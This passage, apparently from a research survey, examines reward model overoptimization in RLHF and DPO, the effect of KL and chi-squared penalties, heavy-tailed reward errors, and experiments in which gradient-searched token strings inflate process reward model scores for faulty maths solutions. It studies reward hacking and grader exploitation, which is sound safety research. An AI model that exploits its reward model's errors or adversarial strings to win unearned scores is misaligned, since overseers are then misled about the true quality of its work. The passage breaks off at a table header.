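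Uneven errors in the reward model, as in the earlier example of rare strange outputs, can explain a fall in quality back toward the base policy's level. If those errors are independent of quality, they can't explain a fall below that level, because the better of two outputs with equal errors still scores higher. Both fitted formulas eventually drop below zero, which is the base policy's level. A policy that falls that far must be exploiting a reward model that particularly overrates some kinds of poor output.

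Gao and colleagues think extremal failure causes most of the decline. As the policy moves away from the base policy, its outputs become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. They connect this with the β in the formulas, which shrank for larger reward models, as it would if those models extrapolate better. They attribute the difference between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves to regressional failure. This is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the experiment did not test it separately. In a comment on the forum post, one participant agreed that some regressional failure can be separated cleanly but called the rest "a bit blurry".

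They did not expect their curves to capture adversarial failure, because their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that the formulas may stop working, perhaps abruptly, if later models can do so.

### The same decline without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, a related family of training methods, make it doubtful that the falling curve shows a policy searching for flaws in its reward model. These methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r with a multiple of the logarithm of an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The policy thus lowers its loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected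 one. It generates no outputs and receives no scores during training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, each with seven settings of the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its base. As the gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

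With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the base policy. Win rates also fell within single training runs. Policies with loose limits on their movement often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse while training on the rest. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to decline almost at once. IPO was the least prone to decline, and its largest policy showed little or none.

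Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with about half the typical error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so the good fit shouldn't count as strong evidence for the logarithm in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a policy can deteriorate even when it isn't optimizing a score, because the comparisons leave most of its behaviour undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, and that the dataset contains two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability. It is the same whether each gets a probability of one half or the policy gives nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody judged, and splits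 the rest equally between the other two. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, the researchers found that all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the data.

Length was part of the problem on the summarization task, and smaller policies relied on it more heavily. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the curves but did not remove the decline, and might have made it worse. A policy's implied scores also gave no useful warning of the decline, because how accurately they predicted human choices had little to do with how good its summaries were.

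Overoptimization can therefore arise simply because a policy goes beyond what its preference data supports. In ordinary RLHF, the policy also samples outputs and receives scores for them, which gives it another way to encounter the reward model's errors. But similar hump-shaped curves appear with and without this sampling, so the curve alone can't show that sampling caused the hump.

### How common is the decline?

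Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every output's true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the outputs perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that select among sampled outputs. The analysis found that, depending on the conditions, the true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

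In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the hump appears in problems small enough to solve almost exactly. They used grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then computed the best policy for each proxy while gradually weakening a term that kept the policy random.

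The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. In the rest, it typically kept rising as optimization increased. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so nearly every proxy here must have ranked some pair of policies wrongly. Yet in about four out of five cases, optimization didn't end in a decline. The 19.3% isn't an estimate for language models, because it depends on how the researchers sampled their environments and how close to the true reward they made their proxies. They also counted any drop, however small.

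They explain the decline geometrically. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction within it. As long as the proxy points less than 90 degrees away from the true reward, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards. When it reaches a face, it has to move along the face instead, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

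For example, suppose an agent can spend hours on two activities. The true reward gives 2 points for each hour of the first and takes away half a point for each hour of the second, while the proxy gives 1 point per hour of the first and 2 per hour of the second. The proxy rises most steeply when the agent adds two hours of the second activity for every hour of the first, which raises the true reward by 2 − 1 = 1 point. Now suppose only one hour of the first activity is available. After using it, the agent can raise the proxy only by doing more of the second. Each extra hour lowers the true reward by half a point, so the 1-point gain is gone after two more hours.

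The decline is therefore more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger, and when the policy has already hit several limits. Karwowski and colleagues used this to design an early-stopping rule. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle, and it ends training once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls so low that some true reward within that bound could be decreasing. In their experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough for the worst case, which is usually not the actual one.

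The gold score has also risen and then fallen in language models trained with newer kinds of grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and then tested the policies on harder questions outside the training set. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. The medical policy lost only about 3 points on the same measure, so runs of the same method can decline at very different rates.

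### How much can preference data buy?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

In other words, the scarcer of the two resources sets the limit, and adding more of the other doesn't help.

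They derive this from a stylized problem. There is a large universe of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its choices are average. An improved policy may use the results of M comparisons, but it must stay within K nats of the base policy. Whatever it does, its gain is at most

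σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality, by which a policy can't favour high rewards by much without moving far from one that ignores them. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The limit from M follows from the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than the largest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. That maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

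Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this limit. The policy uses the comparisons to rank √(2M) responses against each other, then chooses the highest-ranked of a random group of relevant ones, with the group's size depending on the KL budget. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the comparisons are noisy.

Extra data raises the ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With σ = 1 and every response relevant to every prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling from 5.2 to 5.6 standard deviations, an increase of 8%. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, since a KL budget beyond ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise the ceiling. For the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, that limit is about 12 nats if every comparison is useful for every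 prompt, and about 5 nats if only one response in a thousand is relevant. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so it is hard to match the budget to the logarithm of the data in practice.

The theory doesn't predict a decline. In the construction that achieves the bound, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward under any policy that relies only on those comparisons. The curve would then level off without falling when optimization exceeds the KL budget. The drop in real curves therefore comes from reward models that score unfamiliar outputs more confidently than their data justify.

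Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To make the comparisons, they generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts with a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them off, giving 300 per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached with best-of-n for any n up to 8,192, which is a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

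They also tried policy tilting, which doesn't train a policy either. It multiplies the probability of each output by the exponential of a constant times its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In theory, this gives the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They approximated it by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, so its KL divergence from the base policy could never exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats.

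For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the proposed formula, the square root of ln M, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Using ln M instead explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The square root of M explained 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted this proxy very slightly better than the proposed formula. For the two larger proxies, the proposed formula fitted significantly better than ln M when the labels were free of noise. The experiments are strong evidence that gains grow slowly, on a logarithmic scale, and weaker evidence for the exact shape.

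The formula also doesn't reflect that the researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Because the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together, the results can't show which mattered. That may also be why the curve started lower than the 2,000-comparison threshold that Gao and colleagues reported, although the two experiments used such different models that a direct comparison means little. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and actual policy training as next steps.

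### Smooth curves and sudden flaws

Gao and colleagues found gradual curves whose coefficients changed steadily with the size of the reward model. A policy five times larger reached its peak gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence. If reinforcement learning worked like a worst-case search, the most natural result would be a sudden break, where the policy finds the reward model's worst error, the proxy reward jumps, and the gold reward collapses. More capable policies would reach that break sooner.

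*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compares best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence. Best-of-n can only pick from what the base policy writes, so it exploits errors that the base policy makes reasonably often. If reinforcement learning had been reaching much worse errors, its gold reward should have been much lower at the same proxy reward. It did lag behind best-of-n at first, but the two curves were broadly similar, and reinforcement learning later reached the higher peak. So in this range, it was mostly exploiting the same ordinary errors as heavy sampling.

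That argument has limits, because a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose that on one prompt the base policy produces a terrible answer once in 1,000 draws, and that the reward model gives it the top score. Best-of-100 picks it 9.5% of the time, best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks it almost always. On the KL scale, the switch happens between about 3.6 and 8.2 nats. On other prompts, terrible answers will be more or less common, so the switch will come earlier or later. Averaged over many prompts, these switches produce a gentle slope. Gao and colleagues' curves are averages of this kind, and their riddle about the thing full of holes shows how jagged the curve for a single prompt can be.

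The curves also do not reach far enough to test for the most extreme flaws. The best-of-n experiments stopped at around 10 nats, while producing a specific nonsense string of the kind a gradient search can find would take more than 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further, but only through outputs it samples. A well-fitted formula describes how the gold reward changes along the path the policy took, but does not describe errors elsewhere.

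Even within the measured range, the curves may hide some of the damage because the setup cannot detect the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the proxies on the GPT-3 architecture. They note that reward models tend to be substantially correlated, which may make the synthetic setting a poor guide to training on real human judgements. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident nonsense, a policy that learns to write it will appear to improve on both curves.

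## Does penalizing drift from the base policy prevent exploitation?

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs, but developers usually include it because they expect a reward model to be most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. Whether the penalty prevents exploitation depends partly on which policy it favours, and that policy can be worked out exactly.

### The policy that the penalty favours

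Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base policy gives output x, r(x) for the reward model's score, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(x) under π) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

The solution is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the base policy's average of exp(r(x)/λ), which makes the new probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the solution, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(x) = λ ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ ln Z. Put that into the objective, and the base probabilities cancel, leaving

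λ ln Z − λ × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof and traces the result to older work on control and inference.

The table shows the formula applied to an invented prompt. The base policy gives an ordinary answer almost 90% of the time (score 0), a good answer 10% of the time (score 2), and an exploit once in 10,000 times (score 5). In the last column, the good answer's true value is assumed to be 2 and the exploit's 0.

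| Penalty strength λ | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Exploits | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0 |

Quality rises and then collapses as the penalty weakens, even though the policy is exactly optimal in every row. The penalty therefore discourages the exploit without removing it. When λ is low enough, the exploit gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

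In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) developed the interpretation of RLHF as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the likelihood of the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that text x is inoffensive and λ = 1, the optimal policy is the base policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Lowering λ gives the reward model's scores more weight as evidence.

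Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward, since nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. Researchers had already seen milder versions, with less fluent and less varied text, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

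That unpenalized optimum is close to what a worst-case search looks for, because it doesn't depend on base probability. With the penalty, an output with base probability p becomes as common as the base policy's typical output only if it scores about λ ln(1/p) higher. With λ = 1, a habit that appears once in 10,000 answers needs a lead of 9.2 points, while the improbable 100-token string from the earlier table of exploit costs needs about 1,150. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5-point lead already means that people should prefer the output 99.3% of the time, so a lead of 1,150 is far outside the range that a reward model can learn from comparisons. A KL penalty of ordinary strength therefore rules out very improbable strings almost completely, but it protects much less against bad habits that the base policy already has.

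The formula also specifies only the policy that training should reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish describing the wanted behaviour badly from failing to approximate that description, and the Bayesian interpretation helps with neither problem. If a reward model overrates padded answers, even ideal Bayesian updating on its scores will shift the policy toward padding. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that policies can exploit a reward model's errors and that their account gives little guidance on choosing λ.

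### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, but the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the base policy was the same at every penalty strength, and the same with no penalty. The penalty's effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping the run early.

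At the same KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The higher proxy reward fits the formula, because the reweighted base policy has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. Penalized training apparently got closer to that policy, and the extra proxy reward came from errors in the reward model.

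The researchers warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO's own limit on each update also slows drift from the base policy, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the researchers didn't know why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly claims that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence.

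Penalizing drift can still help considerably. In an RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, which used a larger reward model as the gold standard, the base policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. However, *Correlated Proxies* reports the result for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest gold reward, and a developer without a gold model would have to choose the strength some other way.

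### When a tiny drift buys an enormous score

The reweighting formula assumes that Z, the average of exp(r(x)/λ) under the base policy, is finite. If very high scores are common enough under that policy, Z is infinite for every λ, and the penalized objective has no optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what can happen in this case.

The reward model's error X is heavy-tailed if extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, meaning that for every positive s, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. Otherwise X is light-tailed, as it is when normally distributed.

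Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The base policy then produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. Now take a policy that does so 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.00000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 ≈ 0.13 nats

and the change adds at least 100 points to the average proxy reward. The actual gain is about 200, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, no policy could gain more than √(2K) from them at a KL divergence of K nats, by the same inequality that limits the gain in Aouad and colleagues' theory. For 0.13 nats that is about 0.5 points.

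Moving a smaller share of outputs further into the tail is cheaper and pays more:

| Errors above | Share of outputs moved there | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from heavy-tailed error | Most that normal error allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | about 200 | 0.51 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.020 | about 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.0027 | about 20,000 | 0.07 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, any target M and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above M. The proof moves about c/t of the outputs to scores above t, which raises the average by at least c while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Since almost all of the policy's outputs are unchanged, its quality is roughly that of the base policy. "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this loss of all benefit from optimization,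 but the theorem doesn't imply that quality falls below the base policy's.

With light-tailed scores, limiting KL divergence limits the gain, which vanishes as the policy approaches the base policy. If error and quality are also independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same division between heavy and light tails when they replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold. When errors are independent of quality, raising the threshold increases quality without limit if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, but the gain in quality eventually disappears if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

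The heavy-tail theorem about KL divergence doesn't require error to be independent of quality, but the optimistic results do, which is their weakness. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and error is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and zero for all others. This error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so harder selection can't keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say quality approaches the average as selection gets harder. But outputs at the upper edge of the middling range come to dominate, so quality instead approaches one standard deviation above average.

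The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so real reward models violate some assumption of the optimistic theorem. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality. For example, the features of a text that trigger large errors may also make the text worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the base policy, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A policy learns from the outputs it samples, and it would need about 100 million samples before expecting to see an exploit of the kind in the first row of the table. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, which may still allow quality to improve. They worry more about training that adjusts the penalty to hold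 KL divergence at a fixed target. More extreme exploits are rarer under the base policy, so producing them adds more KL divergence. To keep the divergence at the target, the policy must either exploit less often or give up some of the quality of its other answers. Kwa and colleagues argue that once the proxy reward is large, the policy does much better by giving up quality.

### What the tails look like

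A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they behave like heavy-tailed scores over the range a policy can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Random tokens poorly represent a policy's outputs, so the result for the chat model's texts matters more.

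Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. The chat model would write that sequence with probability about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could raise the average by as much as 5 standard deviations. This is almost the reverse of the heavy-tail scenario. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the test measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them.

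*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with such measurements. Zhou scored the outputs of four open language models with a toxicity classifier, using 30,000 prompts for each, and estimated the tail index of the scores. This index is positive for a heavy, power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail, and negative for a tail with an upper bound. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, so they can't have a heavy tail, yet the four estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. Most of the fits also failed a standard goodness-of-fit test. After converting the scores to log-odds, Zhou got estimates between −0.18 and 0 for the most extreme 1% of scores, all consistent with light tails.

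Small samples were just as misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates changed with sample size. Bradley–Terry scores are already on a log-odds scale, so Zhou's converted results are the better comparison for reward models, and they agree with the earlier finding. But the scorer was a toxicity classifier, which may not behave like a model of general preferences.

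In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that KL control can fail when rewards have heavy tails. They created those tails by distorting the rewards or attacking the reward model at the token level, and they leave open how often ordinary reward models produce them. Based on published measurements, the more pressing problem for KL penalties is that errors depend on quality.

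### Charging more for rare outputs

The heavy-tail examples work because KL divergence charges so little for making a very rare output less rare. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the new probability and the base probability, where KL divergence averages only its logarithm:

χ² = (average of π(x)/π₀(x) under π) − 1

An output that has become a million times more likely counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average. From the first row to the last in the table of heavy-tailed errors, KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0027 nats, while chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

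*Correlated Proxies* turns this into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the base policy's outputs, and measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then for any policy that uses only outputs the base policy could produce,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²]

The proof splits the proxy reward into ρ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. The remainder has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise its average by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

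Unlike the optimistic KL theorem, this bound holds however errors depend on quality, and it allows heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a policy can still gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but not with limited chi-squared divergence. The 1/t² errors used earlier have tails slightly too heavy for the bound, because their variance is infinite.

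The table gives a conservative threshold for how strong the correlation must be to guarantee that best-of-n does no harm, assuming the proxy scores are normally distributed.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

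With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees improvement for best-of-10 but not for best-of-100. Best-of-100 will often still improve the answers, but the correlation alone doesn't ensure it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. Developers can use it as a check, because if the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen.

The guarantee leads to the training objective of maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A better reward model therefore needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

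For language models, the measured benefit of the chi-squared penalty over KL was small. In the RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a gold reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. Results also varied less between the five training runs with chi-squared, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL.

Where the penalty applies matters more for agents that act over many steps. RLHF usually penalizes differences in how the policy chooses each action, and many small differences can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and unpenalized training lowered it to −599.0. Penalizing action choices did not improve on the base policy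 with either KL or chi-squared divergence. Penalizing differences in the states the policy reached and the actions it took there raised the true reward to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared divergence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved a related result for a method like DPO that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They bound how far the trained policy can fall short of any chosen alternative policy. With a suitable penalty, the main part of the bound is proportional to

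√(C × squared estimation error)

where C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of the alternative policy from the base policy. The trained policy is then nearly as good as any alternative that the data cover well, and the bound says little about alternatives that rely on outputs the base policy almost never writes. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee in general. A low average error on the base policy's outputs can hide large errors on rare ones, and KL divergence charges too little for making those common. Zhang and colleagues extend the approach with Rényi divergences, a family that includes both KL divergence and, at order two, ln(1 + χ²). Their higher-order penalties reduced the inflated scores and kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did, on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed.

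### A planner that applies the formula directly

Training only approximates the reweighted base policy, so a bad result might come from the training algorithm. Robot planners offer a cleaner test because they can reweight sampled actions directly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner whose base policy was trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner samples 256 action sequences around the base policy's plan, scores each with a learned reward model, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), the same formula as in the KL-penalized optimum, so a smaller λ optimizes the learned reward more strongly. Even if one sequence gets all the weight, the KL divergence from the sampled sequences is at most ln 256, or about 5.5 nats, per step.

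The tasks were simulations, and the planner used the true simulator to predict what each sequence would do, so scoring errors were the most likely cause of any drop in return. To check whether planning itself lowered the return, Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with the true reward. On a simulated running robot, searching harder against the learned reward model lowered the true return from 480 to 262, while searching harder against the true reward raised it from 884 to 980. On a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, search against a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons lowered the return from 707 to 504. On a window-opening task, though, search against the learned model helped at every amount of data.

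Human labels gave the worst result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing how either clip had scored. The judgements matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could decide, and the resulting reward model was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, the best in the study. Yet hard search against it never opened the drawer in 20 runs and scored 216, while the base policy opened it every time and scored 898. The main cause seems to have been the 55 pairs the labeller couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when only the decided pairs were in true order. The planner mostly chooses among similar sequences, so the reward model has to rank close pairs correctly, and accuracy on easier comparisons is weak evidence that it can. The 500-comparison model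 was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had only a 0.07 correlation with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

Bakshi and Bose show that, for small movements away from the base policy, the true gain is about √2 × ρ × σ × √KL, where ρ is that correlation, measured on the proposals, and σ is the spread of their true returns. Applied to the proxy reward itself, the same calculation gives a rise proportional to √KL. This explains the start of a pattern that Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained, in which the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL during RLHF.

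Switching to chi-squared weights didn't fix the problem. With the same hard setting of λ, the drawer return was 480 instead of 504 with the synthetic labels and 211 instead of 216 with the human ones. Chi-squared weights mostly helped where they moved the plan less, and at equal distance the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold reward depended on how far a policy moved and not on the penalty.

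Choosing the distance well did help. Bakshi and Bose proved that when only the spread of the scoring errors across the planner's proposals is known, the safest rule is to use chi-squared weights with λ√χ² equal to that spread. If the spread of the errors is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, the safest choice is not to search. They estimated the error spread by comparing the reward model with the true ranking on 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. With the synthetic labels, the resulting planner succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two arm tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the base policy's return. With the human labels on the drawer task, it did not search. This caution reduced its gain on the window task, where searching hard would have worked better.

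A deployed robot has no access to a true ranking, so the researchers also tried calibrating the rule with human rankings of the 100 pairs. With rankings from the person who had labelled the training data, the planner relied too heavily on its reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

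## Do reinforcement learning and adversarial attacks find the same flaws?

Gold reward curves don't identify the errors behind a decline. So to learn whether training reaches a grader's worst errors, researchers have to attack the grader directly, train a policy against it, and compare the outputs. Only a few groups have done this. Tiwari and colleagues made the fullest comparison, running three tests on process reward models for mathematics.

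### Three tests of process reward models

The team studied two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the team used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model is meant to find the first mistake, so the team used the lowest step score.

In the first test, the researchers had GPT-4o edit existing solutions, without any optimization, and measured how the scores from the two larger models changed. Rewording a solution, padding it, shortening it or reordering the sentences within a step should make no difference, and the average change was never more than 0.04. Corrupting the logic should lower the score sharply. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. Inserting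 an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's by 0.78 and Skywork's by only 0.15. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the paper is inconsistent, because its text describes Skywork as the model that catches the mismatch but its summary statistics show a larger average drop for Qwen.

Someone choosing a grader from these results would probably conclude that style hardly matters to either model and that Qwen is stricter about errors.

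The second test was the gradient search over tokens. The researchers optimized one string across eight faulty solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and then tried it on eight faulty solutions from the 2025 competition. They placed the string after the solution for the Skywork models. For Qwen they placed it before the solution, because that model looks for the first mistake and text after that point can't affect it.

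On the small Skywork model, adding 100 optimized tokens raised the average score of faulty reasoning from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens also raised the score of the unseen 2025 solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The attack had much less effect on the larger Skywork model, where the score rose from 0.287 to 0.346. It failed against Qwen, where the score of the faulty solutions fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

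In the third test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on the 2024 problems with the process reward model's score as its only reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Grader | Faulty solutions before the attack | With 100 optimized tokens | Score after reinforcement learning | Accuracy during training |
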